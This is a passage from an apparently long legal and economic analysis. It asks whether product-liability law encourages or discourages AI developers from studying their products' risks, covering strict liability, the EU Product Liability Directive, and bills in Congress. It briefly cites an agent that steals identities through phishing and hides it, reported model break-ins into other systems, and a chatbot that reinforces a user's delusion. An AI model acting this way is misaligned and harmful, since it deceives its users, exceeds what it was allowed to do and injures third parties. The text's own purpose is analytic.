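These decisions weaken the information-forcing argument less than their number suggests. *Vassallo*, one of them, allows evidence of poor testing to support a claim about design, manufacturing or warnings. *Borel* was a failure-to-warn case, and the Fifth Circuit later held, again under Texas law, that a claim of inadequate testing belongs within a claim for failure to warn. Paul would lose little by having to argue that Alder should have tested its chatbot and would then have warned him. The rule mainly defeats plaintiffs who can show poor testing but can't show a defect that better testing would have found.

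### Proving what the missing test would have found

Plaintiffs have more trouble with causation. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), on Bexis's list, a woman blamed an oral contraceptive for her illness and said its maker should have run more clinical studies. A California appeals court refused to presume that those studies would have established the link. The Kansas Supreme Court took a similar position in a 1980 case about an anesthetic.

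Even a jury that has heard all the evidence may be unable to settle the matter. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (California Court of Appeal, 1999), another breast-implant case, the jury at the second trial could not agree on causation in the negligent-testing claim. The appeals court then upheld a ruling for the manufacturer on that claim.

Weil thinks AI makes this harder still. As Ramakrishnan describes his argument, a plaintiff has to show that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard, which is hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. For instance, some courts presume that a plaintiff would have obeyed a warning they never saw, because hardly anyone can prove it.

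In older cases, too, courts left the question to juries. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) describes a 1970 California case about plastic tubing that doctors made into heart catheters, and which kinked when heated or soaked. The court treated whether a reasonable test would have revealed the problem as a question of fact. *Avoiding product liability claims* reports that most courts that could identify a test that would have exposed the defect have found the manufacturer liable. It adds that the decisions leave unclear whether the plaintiff must prove that such a test existed.

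Jones could not run her own clinical trial, but an expert for a plaintiff suing an AI developer can run a test the developer skipped, even years later, if the developer has kept that version of the chatbot. The plaintiff's lawyers can also request usage data in discovery and try to make the comparison that the developer never made. A judge might limit that request to protect other users' privacy, and the data may no longer exist. Still, a developer that skips a study can't be sure that nobody will do it later and present the results to a jury.

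### Whether juries punish knowledge more than ignorance

Ramakrishnan warns that the records of a company's diligence also give plaintiffs' lawyers "attack surface." Such records can increase punitive damages, and in practice awards for pain and suffering also tend to grow with how badly the jury thinks the defendant behaved. A jury may well be angrier at executives who read a report and did nothing than at executives who never asked for one.

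Whether this makes research a bad investment depends on what the company does next. Suppose again that Alder's chatbot does $10 million of harm a year, and that a $3 million safeguard would prevent half of it. If Alder has not studied the danger, victims might recover half of their losses on average, which would cost the company $5 million a year. If it has studied the danger and installed the safeguard, they might recover only a fifth of the remaining $5 million, because Alder can show that it took care. Liability and the safeguard would then cost $4 million together, so a study costing less than $1 million would pay for itself within a year. But if Alder ignores the study, victims might recover nine-tenths of their losses plus an equal sum in punitive damages, or $18 million in all.

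With these figures, a company should look for bad news if it expects to act on it, and otherwise has a strong reason to avoid it. The result also depends on how much victims can recover from a company that never looked. If they recovered only a tenth of their losses, staying ignorant would cost Alder $1 million a year, less than it would pay if it ran any study.

### Risks that only the developer can see

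Drug cases confirm that ignorance is a poor defense once a danger is public. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the Supreme Court of California let a patient sue a drug company for failing to warn of risks that were known or "reasonably scientifically knowable." Under *Feldman v. Lederle*, a New Jersey case about an antibiotic that turned a girl's teeth gray, liability extends to dangers that a drug maker should have known of from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge."

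A plaintiff who can't show that anyone knew of the danger may lose. The law firm Nutter describes a 2017 case in which a Massachusetts town sued Monsanto over PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. One of the town's claims failed because the town could not show that Monsanto had known of the health risks at the relevant time.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that AI developers could often keep plaintiffs in this position. People can use common sense to foresee how other people will behave, but not how an AI system will, so whether a harm is foreseeable largely depends on how diligently the developer has studied its system. Yet developers currently have the least incentive to do that work. Rane would have courts presume that AI should not be used where it could seriously harm people, and let developers rebut that presumption by publishing analyses of their models' behavior,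 along with independent tests and data that outsiders can check. Publishing would then help a developer in court, but the need for such a reform suggests that existing law doesn't force developers to look hard enough.

*Borel* offers a partial answer, because it requires research in proportion to the danger. If psychiatrists have shown that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion in a test conversation, a reasonable developer might have to search its own records to learn how often this happens to real users. Outside research on part of a danger could create a duty to investigate the rest. But if a chatbot slightly raised the suicide rate among lonely users, and no outsider had reason to suspect the chatbot, that duty would not help the users' families. The information-forcing argument is weakest for risks like this one.

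### Where the two positions predict different conduct

Wagner would expect little research on risks that only the company can detect, and the information-forcing view gives little reason to expect more. Both positions imply more testing for dangers that outsiders can demonstrate. They differ more clearly over what a company does after plaintiffs have used its own studies against it. Wagner's argument implies that the company will cut back its work on the disputed danger, but the information-forcing view implies that it will do more, because everyone now knows it had notice and its best remaining defense is a prompt and careful response.

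If the information-forcing position is right, once one developer begins testing for a danger, others should follow even if no regulator tells them to, because a jury may treat the test as standard practice. Defendants with good testing records should also win more often, settle for less or pay lower insurance premiums than careless ones. If careful companies pay just as much, executives have little reason to accept their lawyers' advice to test more.

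Bad publicity could also make a company test more. One could separate its effect from that of liability by comparing research on physical injuries with research on harms for which courts rarely award damages, such as lost writing skills. If both grew equally after a scandal, concern for reputation would be the better explanation.

The argument applies less to publication. A company has to publish only as much as an adequate warning requires, which may be far less than other researchers would want to know. Lawsuits could therefore lead a developer to study a danger more closely while publishing less about it.

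## The argument for liability that does not depend on knowledge

Wagner's argument and the information-forcing argument are both based on the assumption that what a company pays depends on what it knew or should have found out. Other scholars think liability should not depend on this, because the company decides how much research to do and can therefore influence its own liability.

A safety study can hurt a company in court by showing notice, proving causation or supporting punitive damages, and no single reform deals with all three.

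### Strict liability for AI harms

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil's summary of his law review article, proposes strict liability for a class of AI harms. Weil argues that victims will often be unable to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. He gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Strict liability would give the driver reason to consider those questions too. It would also give an AI developer reason to consider a different model design or a longer internal trial, even if no court would find the developer negligent for doing without them.

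Courts could impose liability that does not depend on a developer's knowledge through the doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities. It covers uncommon activities that carry a foreseeable and high risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful. Weil thinks courts could apply it to training and deploying AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control, or that state legislatures could direct them to do so. Foreseeability would still matter, but courts would ask whether the activity is dangerous rather than what one developer's staff had noticed. A defendant might reply that the doctrine does not apply because running a chatbot is a common activity.

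Strict liability would change Alder's choices because its damages would no longer depend on what it knew. Take the same $10 million of yearly harm and the same $3 million safeguard that halves it. Victims no longer have to prove carelessness, but suppose they recover only 70 percent of their losses, because some never sue and others can't prove causation. If Alder never studies the danger, it pays $7 million a year. If it studies the danger and installs the safeguard, it pays $3.5 million in damages and $3 million for the safeguard, or $6.5 million. If it studies the danger and does nothing, it pays $7 million, the same as if it had never studied it. Under negligence, with the figures used earlier, ignoring the study cost $18 million.

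In this example, strict liability removes the penalty for having notice. It also removes the discount for having taken care, so the study saves Alder only half a million dollars a year, before the cost of the study itself. Even that saving depends on the study not making causation easier to prove. If the study raised the victims' recovery to 90 percent, Alder would pay $7.5 million after studying and fixing the problem, and would be better off not doing the study. Strict liability therefore leaves Wagner's penalty for knowledge in place wherever the company's research is what proves causation. Whether strict liability would make firms investigate also depends on what they could do with the findings.

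The $7 million for a company that ignores its own study excludes punitive damages, which victims could still seek if executives had consciously disregarded the danger. Some AI disasters could be too large for any company to pay for, or could leave no working courts, so the prospect of a lawsuit can't deter them. Weil would therefore add punitive damages to smaller cases in which a similar failure could have caused a much larger disaster, without requiring malice or recklessness. The amount would reflect the disaster's expected cost, but only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller accident would also have made the disaster less likely. He also suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance as a system's dangerous capabilities increase, so they would have to persuade an insurer before going ahead.

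This would make punitive damages depend less on what executives knew. But someone would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened, and the developer's own research would often be the best evidence. If a developer had estimated the risk at one in a thousand, plaintiffs could use that estimate against it. Weil acknowledges a different problem, that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely.

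Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability partly because AI benefits people other than the developer. If a model helps a laboratory find a drug, the developer collects a subscription fee and patients get most of the value. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might hold back a model that does more good than harm. Negligence accounts for this because a jury can consider the benefits to everyone when it decides what was reasonable. Weil replies that if AI is as promising as its supporters think, companies will still have strong incentives to invest even if they have to pay for the harm.

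Weil also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides what it has done. Under the bill, a victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it. The victim would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. Some torts require a particular state of mind. The court would presume that the agent had it if a jury would infer it from the same conduct by a person, but the developer could rebut that presumption.

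Liability under this rule can depend on what the user could have foreseen, but not on what the developer knew. A developer might therefore gain by publishing a risk. If it warned that its agents sometimes commit fraud when told to make money, it could argue that the user should have foreseen the fraud. This incentive might lead developers to publish useful disclosures or long lists of every conceivable failure.

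The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a broader rule for states to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. According to the institute, victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could never defend itself by showing that its model had acted unexpectedly. This would remove the developer's knowledge from compensation claims about as completely as a statute can, but only for catastrophes, so Paul could not use it.

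### Making untested companies disprove causation

Wagner's own reform would shift the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had not done basic safety testing. Such a manufacturer would have to show that its product did not cause the plaintiff's illness. She presents this as a way to fix the incentive without overhauling tort law or imposing devastating costs on manufacturers.

Take the solvent again, with its one-in-ten chance of doing $500 million of harm. A company that never tested it expected to pay only $1 million, because victims could rarely prove their case. Suppose that the untested company now had to disprove causation and failed 60 percent of the time. Its expected liability would be

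0.1 × 0.6 × $500 million = $30 million,

even before it paid any workers whose cancers had nothing to do with the solvent. A $3 million study before launch would be an easy decision. So would the study halfway through the solvent's commercial life, which still has an expected cost of $18 million.

Some of that money would go to people the solvent had not harmed. A company with a harmless but untested product might pay for cancers with other causes, because it could not prove that its product was not to blame. Wagner's distinction between preventable and trans-scientific uncertainty partly answers this objection, since the company could have avoided this position by paying for ordinary tests. But even good tests can't always show what caused one worker's cancer, so a company that had not tested its product might have to prove something that no test could have shown.

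The reform would also do little to encourage research beyond the required minimum. Once a company had done its basic tests, the burden of proof would return to the plaintiff, and any further study could again supply evidence against the company. For chemicals, even the minimum would be a great improvement. For AI, courts would first have to decide what counts as basic testing. If they required only simulated conversations before release, Alder could comply without studying the effects of long conversations on real users.

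If basic testing did include usage data, the reform would cover the risks for which the information-forcing argument is weakest. The family of a lonely user who died by suicide could make a developer that had skipped this testing prove that its chatbot did not cause the death. However, most suicides have other causes, and lawyers would have reason to sue whenever a heavy user died. A developer might then do the required testing mainly to avoid those suits, which is roughly what Wagner wants.

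### Making the failure to investigate the wrong

Margaret Berger, a scholar of evidence law, went further in *Eliminating General Causation*, a 1997 essay in the *Columbia Law Review*. She proposed that plaintiffs no longer have to prove *general causation*, meaning that the product can cause their kind of illness. A company would be liable for failing to develop and share the information needed to judge its product's risks.

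This contradicts the reasoning in *Kociemba* and similar decisions, where courts held that skipping a test does not by itself injure anyone. Berger argues that a company wrongs people when it exposes them to a product without finding out whether it is dangerous. The company could then be liable for its ignorance even if no scientist ever established the danger. Wagner's reform would still let the company win by disproving causation, but Berger's approach bases liability on the failure to do the research.

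Berger's proposal is also unusual in covering secrecy as well as ignorance. If courts applied her approach to chatbots, Alder could be liable for keeping its report secret, and publishing it would be part of its defense. The other reforms would give Alder at most an indirect reason to publish.

The difficulty is that liability would no longer depend on whether the product hurt anyone. Alder exposed all 20 million of its heavy users to a danger that it did not disclose. Without a link between the chatbot and an injury, a court would struggle to decide which users deserve money, or how much. A company might owe large damages for failing to study a product that turned out to be safe. American courts still generally require proof of general causation, meaning that the product can cause the kind of injury alleged.

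### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

In some product cases, the accident itself is enough evidence of a defect. If the steering of a new car locks on a straight road, a jury may infer that the car was defective even if nobody can find the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would bring a similar *malfunction doctrine* into negligence law for AI. It would apply when a model's behavior closely resembles a person's crime or intentional tort, or when the model clearly performs less safely than people can legitimately expect. The plaintiff could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

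The agent that stole identities would qualify easily. Its victims would not need an expert to identify the safeguard the developer should have used, or an internal email showing that someone had foreseen the problem. They would still have to prove causation and damages, and the jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care, which would be irrelevant under the Rhode Island bill.

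The doctrine therefore makes proof easier but still ties liability to knowledge. One advantage over strict liability is that a developer could defend itself by showing the jury a good testing record. A developer that had tested nothing would have little defense and would face more risk than it does now. But a study that found a danger the developer then ignored would be as damaging as it is now.

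Weil's objection to negligence also still applies, because victims would get nothing from a developer that followed every established practice and released a dangerous model anyway. And the doctrine does not cover harms that never look like malfunctions, such as a slight rise in suicides among lonely users. Paul's case is less clear. People can reasonably expect a chatbot not to confirm that the neighbors are planning a murder, but Alder would say the chatbot was only being agreeable, as its users wanted.

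A version of this idea is before Congress in the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would create federal claims against developers for defective design and failure to warn, among other things. It would also let a court infer a defect without proof of a specific one.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

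The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, doesn't require victims to prove carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes medically recognized harm to mental health, so Paul might have a claim for a psychotic episode even if he had never jumped.

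Article 9 deals with evidence. Once claimants have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. Article 10 then tells courts when to presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- Courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
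- They presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- They presume a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Under Article 11, it can also escape liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when it put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. A developer that keeps updating its chatbot may control it for years, so it can't rely only on the state of knowledge at launch.

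The word "objective" removes most of the benefit of ignorance. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the 1985 directive to mean the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular producer knew or what its industry usually did. Claimants thus don't have to prove what the company knew, but the company can still use the state of scientific knowledge as a defense. Countries may remove this defense, and Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old directive.

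The outcome is less clear when only the developer could have found the defect. A claimant would argue that Alder could have discovered the danger, because the transcripts were on its servers. Alder would reply that no accessible science had given it a reason to search them. If courts accept Alder's argument, a developer could still benefit from not examining its own data.

The disclosure rule might even discourage some research. Most European countries have nothing like American discovery, so an internal study that would once have stayed private could now reach a claimant. A company that never did the study can't be faulted under Article 9 for failing to hand it over. But according to the directive's preamble, evidence can include documents the defendant has to create by compiling material it already holds. So a court could make Alder assemble its usage records, which would give the claimant's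 experts much of what they need to do the study themselves.

### Bills in Congress

American legislators have not settled on either approach. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for what their agents do or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Two proposals from the fall of 2026 differ on this point.

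Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Targeted News Service, which carried her announcement, calls it a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates before formally introducing a bill. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make suing easier for third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

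On that description, liability under the CLAIM Act would not depend on what the developer knew, for the harms the Act covers. Plaintiffs would not need a developer's internal studies to show that it had notice, although they might still want them to prove causation. The draft may not cover Paul, because he was using the chatbot himself.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would keep liability tied to knowledge. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Operators, who run the agents, would be liable if they knew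 that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

When Hawley announced the bill on September 29, he planned to make companies liable for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness would be harder to prove than "should have known." Two days later, Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced the bill. As of mid-October, Congress had passed neither this bill nor Trahan's draft.

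The Hawley-Murphy bill would make tests of hacking ability legally significant, since a developer that ran them would have actual knowledge of what its agent could do. Leading developers could hardly claim ignorance even without such tests, because they have disclosed several incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. For them, most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A smaller company with an untested agent could more easily argue that it could not have known about the danger. The bill's criminal penalties may also make executives wary of seeing bad test results, because Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

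At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The Trump administration prefers existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents show how careful developers must be.

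On October 9, Eastland reports, the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately or face unspecified consequences. If liability continues to depend on knowledge, each disclosure will give plaintiffs in later cases dated proof that the developer knew what its models could do. A strict liability rule like Trahan's would make that proof less valuable, so developers would have one less reason to delay disclosure.

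## When a firm gains by investigating its own product

A company deciding whether to pay for a safety study can compare its expected losses with and without the study. Economists' models of this choice separate the effect of the liability rule from the effect of victims' ability to prove their case without the company's help, which lawyers discuss less.

### One product under four liability rules

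Suppose a company is about to launch a product that it thinks has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The figures in this example are invented. A dangerous product will cause $100 million of harm if nobody fixes it. A fix costs $15 million and cuts the harm to $10 million. The company can run a $3 million study that would show for certain whether the product is dangerous.

Doing nothing has an expected cost to society of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Installing the fix without checking whether the product needs it costs 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 17. Studying the product first and fixing it only if it is dangerous costs 3 + 0.2 × (15 + 10) = 8. Studying first costs society the least, so a good liability rule should make it the company's cheapest choice too.

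Let *a* be the attribution probability if the company does no study. Assume that a study makes all harm left after the fix traceable, so victims can prove it.

If the company is liable only for risks it knew about, it pays nothing when it doesn't investigate. Investigating costs 3, plus a 20 percent chance of paying 15 for the fix. That is an expected cost of 6, so the company won't investigate.

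Under a "should have known" rule, an ignorant company expects to pay 20*a*. A company that studies the product and fixes it has taken due care and owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it again pays 6. Ignorance is cheaper if *a* is below 0.3. Under strict liability, the company must also pay for the remaining harm, which raises the cost of studying and fixing the product to 8 and the threshold to 0.4.

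Finally, suppose that juries make a company pay three times the remaining harm because it had a report on the danger in its files, even though it installed the fix. Studying then costs 3 + 0.2 × (15 + 30) = 12, and ignorance is cheaper unless *a* is at least 0.6.

| Rule | Cost of ignorance | Cost of studying, then fixing | Ignorance is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for known risks only | 0 | 6 | always |
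| "Should have known," nothing owed after due care | 20*a* | 6 | *a* < 0.3 |
| Strict liability | 20*a* | 8 | *a* < 0.4 |
| "Should have known," but juries charge triple after a study | 20*a* | 12 | *a* < 0.6 |

Fixing the product blindly costs the company at least 15, so it is never the cheapest option.

Liability for known risks only is the worst of these rules because a company that stays ignorant pays nothing, however easily victims can prove their cases. Under the other three, the decision depends on *a*. If *a* is 0.1, ignorance costs the company 2, which is less than the study costs under all three. If *a* is 0.7, ignorance costs 14, which is more than the study under all three. Switching among these three rules changes the company's decision only if *a* is between 0.3 and 0.6. Under any rule that can hold an ignorant company liable, making harms easier to trace may therefore produce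 more research than changing the rule would.

Strict liability does slightly worse here than "should have known" because, as in Alder's case, the company must pay for remaining harm that its own study has made traceable. If the study did not make that harm easier to trace, studying would cost 3 + 0.2 × (15 + 10*a*), or 6 + 2*a*, and the threshold would fall to one-third. That assumption is probably more realistic for injuries that chatbot transcripts already document.

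### When victims can always prove their case

Much of the standard theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In the basic model, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), *x* is what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* is the harm an accident does. Society wants to minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

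the cost of care plus the expected harm. The level of care that does so is *x*\*. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an accident does 100 of harm and has a 15 percent chance of happening if nobody takes care. Spending 3 cuts the chance to 10 percent, and spending 6 cuts it to 8 percent. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so *x*\* is 3.

Under strict liability, the company pays both parts of this sum, so it chooses *x*\*. Under negligence, if courts set due care at *x*\*, the company spends exactly that much because it then owes no damages.

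In this basic model the company already knows how dangerous its product is. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a company that doesn't know how much harm an accident would do but can find out before choosing its level of care. According to the summary of his results in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information and then to take the right amount of care. The worked example gives the same answer if *a* is 1, because the company's three options then cost it 20, 17 and 8, just as they cost society.

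Under negligence, the result depends on how courts treat a company that never looked. Bajtelsmit and Thistle distinguish four versions of the rule:

- Under *complete* negligence, failing to find out is itself negligent. An ignorant company pays for any harm, however much care it took.
- Under *unconditional* negligence, courts require the care that would have been right for a company that knew the truth, even if finding out was not worth the cost.
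- Under *conditional* negligence, courts require that level of care only if finding out was worth the cost. Otherwise they require what was sensible for an ignorant company.
- Under *actual-information* negligence, courts require the care that was right given what the company really knew.

Constructive knowledge most resembles the conditional version, since a reasonable company investigates only when doing so is worth the cost.

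Under the actual-information rule, a company sometimes gains by studying its own product. The company in the example knows, without any study, that there is a one-in-five chance of danger. Installing the fix blindly costs 15 and prevents expected harm of 18, so a court would expect even an ignorant company to install it. Staying ignorant therefore costs the company 15 and studying costs it 6, so it studies. But if the fix costs 25, installing it blindly is no longer reasonable, and an ignorant company can do nothing and owe nothing. Studying would cost it 8, so it stays ignorant, even though a study would cut the total cost to society from 20 to 10. A rule based on actual knowledge does the most damage where fixes are expensive and the company has only a mild suspicion of danger.

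Negligence can also lead companies to spend too much on research. If *a* is 1, an ignorant company under the complete rule minimizes its expected cost by fixing the product blindly and paying for the remaining harm, for a total of 17. A company that knows the truth expects to pay only 3, for the fix. The ignorant company would therefore spend up to 14 on a study worth 12 to society. The difference of 2 is the expected remaining harm, which victims bear once the company has taken due care. Shavell and Louis Kaplow made this general criticism of negligence in 1992.

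These results all assume that a company that ought to pay does pay. Comparing liability with taxes on harmful activities, Shavell notes that liability gives a weaker incentive the more likely injurers are to escape suit.

### When outsiders may never trace the harm

The law professor David Dana made that possibility central to his model in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (2010). He considers products, such as a wrinkle cream, that contain engineered particles tens of thousands of times smaller than the width of a hair. Few customers know which creams contain such particles, and almost nobody keeps a record of the cosmetics they have used. If the cream made people ill decades later, they would have as much trouble proving the cause as Wagner's cancer victims.

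Dana's company can test the cream before launch, while it is on sale, or at both stages. Results from the later test arrive when many people have used the cream but much of its commercial life remains. The model has four kinds of variables:

- *D* is the damage the product has done. *D*₂ is the damage by the time the later test reports, and *D*₃ is the damage by the end of the product's commercial life.
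- *S* is the liability standard, from 0 to 1. At 0, the company is liable only for what it actually knew, and Dana assumes it would stop selling once it knew. At 1, it pays for all the damage, foreseeable or not. At 0.5, there is an even chance that a court will decide it should have known. Liability is *L* = *D* × *S*, so *L*₂ and *L*₃ are what the company would owe at the two dates.
- *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the chances that the company's earlier and later tests reveal the harm. *P*₃ is the chance that outsiders link the harm to the product without the company's help, which is the attribution probability.
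- *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the costs of the two tests.

The company compares the expected cost of four options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No testing | *P*₃*L*₃ |
| Test before launch only | *R*₁ + (1 − *P*₁)*P*₃*L*₃ |
| Test after launch only | *R*₂ + *P*₂*L*₂ + (1 − *P*₂)*P*₃*L*₃ |
| Test at both stages | *R*₁ + (1 − *P*₁)[*R*₂ + *P*₂*L*₂ + (1 − *P*₂)*P*₃*L*₃] |

The company owes nothing if the earlier test finds harm, because it cancels the launch. If the later test finds harm, the company withdraws the product but owes *L*₂ to the people already exposed. Only the later test can create liability that the company would otherwise have escaped.

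Dana illustrates the problem using a later test that costs almost nothing to run and is almost sure to find any harm. Testing would cost the company *L*₂, or $3 million. Not testing has an expected cost of *P*₃ × *L*₃, which is 0.007 × $400 million, or $2.8 million. The company saves an expected $200,000 by not running a test that would have prevented nearly all the damage.

With a test this good, the company prefers ignorance only if *P*₃ is below *L*₂/*L*₃, which is 0.75 percent here. If outsiders had even a 1 percent chance of discovering the harm, the company would run the test. It would prefer ignorance over a wider range of *P*₃ only if much of the damage had already happened.

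By the same comparison, the liability standard may matter little. If *S* has the same value at both dates, it multiplies both *L*₂ and *L*₃ and drops out of the ratio. A stricter standard then raises the cost of testing and the cost of ignorance in proportion, and the company's choice stays the same. Strictness still matters when research is expensive, because a study costs less relative to the higher liability. Dana points out that raising only *S*₃ would encourage testing by making companies pay more when outsiders made the discovery, but he finds no tradition of such a rule in state law. He proposes limited relief from liability for companies that test.

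A test before launch can't add to the company's liability, but its value to the company also depends on outsiders. The company gains from the test only if *R*₁ is less than *P*₁*P*₃*L*₃, and almost no test meets that condition if *P*₃ is close to zero.

Timing has a large effect in the worked example too. Suppose the company is strictly liable, the harm accrues evenly over the product's life, and the company considers a study halfway through. If the product is dangerous, it has already done 50 of harm, and a fix for 15 would cut the remaining 50 to 5. Studying at that point costs the company 3 + 0.2 × (50 + 15 + 5) = 17, so ignorance is cheaper unless *a* is at least 0.85, compared with 0.4 before launch. A developer that examines its users' conversations only after millions of people have adopted its chatbot is in a similar position, if victims need those conversations to prove their cases.

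Dana expects *P*₃ to depend on labeling, on public and academic research worldwide, and on how much scientific evidence courts demand. If courts accept studies of people but not of animals, for example, *P*₃ may stay low no matter how much laboratory work others do. For AI, outside researchers' access to usage data probably matters most.

### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurers often pay instead of the defendant. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, who found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets. A company may still bear some of the cost through higher premiums after a claim.

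Bajtelsmit and Thistle ask whether insurance makes companies less willing to learn about their own risks. In their model, an accident does damage *d*ₛ if the company's activity is safe and a larger amount, *d*_D, if it is dangerous. The company knows the odds of each but not which kind of activity it has. Finding out lets it choose the right level of care, but also exposes it to what they call *classification risk*, because it must pay more for care and insurance if the activity turns out to be dangerous. A company that stays ignorant can avoid that risk by buying a policy priced for the average.

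Let *A* be the average saving from better-chosen care, and let *ρ* be the most a company would pay to avoid the gamble. Under strict liability with fairly priced insurance, a company gains from investigating its product only if *A* exceeds *ρ*, or *ρ* + *c* if the study costs *c*. Without insurance, free information is always worth having under strict liability, because a company cannot escape the risk by staying ignorant.

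In the worked example with *a* equal to 1, the saving is 17 − 5 = 12 and the study costs 3. A company that studies has an 80 percent chance of facing no further cost and a 20 percent chance of paying 25 for the fix and for coverage of the remaining harm. It would choose ignorance only if it would give up more than 9 to avoid a gamble that costs 5 on average. A large company with many products is unlikely to be that cautious. Classification risk should matter more to a small company. It should also matter more where a study would reveal a danger that no one can cheaply reduce, because *a* is then close to zero and even a slight dislike of risk favors ignorance.

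Insurers could remove this obstacle. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy under which every company pays the same premium, and the insurer refunds the extra cost of care to any company that learns its activity is dangerous and acts on it. In the worked example, each company would pay 5, and the insurer would refund the 15 that a dangerous company spent on the fix. Every company that studied would have a total cost of 8, whatever it found.

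What a company gains by investigating also depends on the liability rule. For a given set of risks, Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that a company values information more under complete negligence than under strict liability, because a company that learns the truth and takes due care escapes liability. Under the conditional rule, learning never leaves a company worse off if information is free. However, they assume that courts make no mistakes and that both courts and insurers can tell whether a company has investigated. In earlier work, they found that if insurers can't tell, a company always gains by learning. They also leave out the chance that nobody traces the harm to the company, which would make insurance cheaper for an ignorant company and strengthen its reason not to investigate.

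### Why a duty to publish may discourage research

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that requiring companies to publish what they find about risks can lead them to find less, even if lawmakers impose the requirement to get more information.

In the model, each company makes a different product at a cost of *c* per unit and sells it at price *p*. The expected harm from one unit is *h*. Neither the company nor its customers know *h* at first, but they know *f*(*h*), the probability of each possible value. The company can learn *h* by paying *k*. A customer who values the product at *v* and must bear any harm buys it if *v* is at least *p* plus the harm they expect. The company's profit when customers expect harm *h* is π(*h*), which falls as *h* rises.

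If disclosure is mandatory, customers assume that a silent company knows nothing, so they expect average harm, E(*h*). The value of a study to the company is

E[π(*h*)] − π(E(*h*)),

its average profit when customers know the truth minus its profit when they expect the average.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Customers suspect as much, and from a silent company they expect harm E(*h*|*N*), where *N* stands for nondisclosure. This is more than E(*h*). The value of a study is now

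∫ [π(*h*) − π(E(*h*|*N*))] *f*(*h*) d*h*,

taken over values of *h* from zero to E(*h*|*N*). In other words, it is the extra profit from good news, weighted by how likely the good news is.

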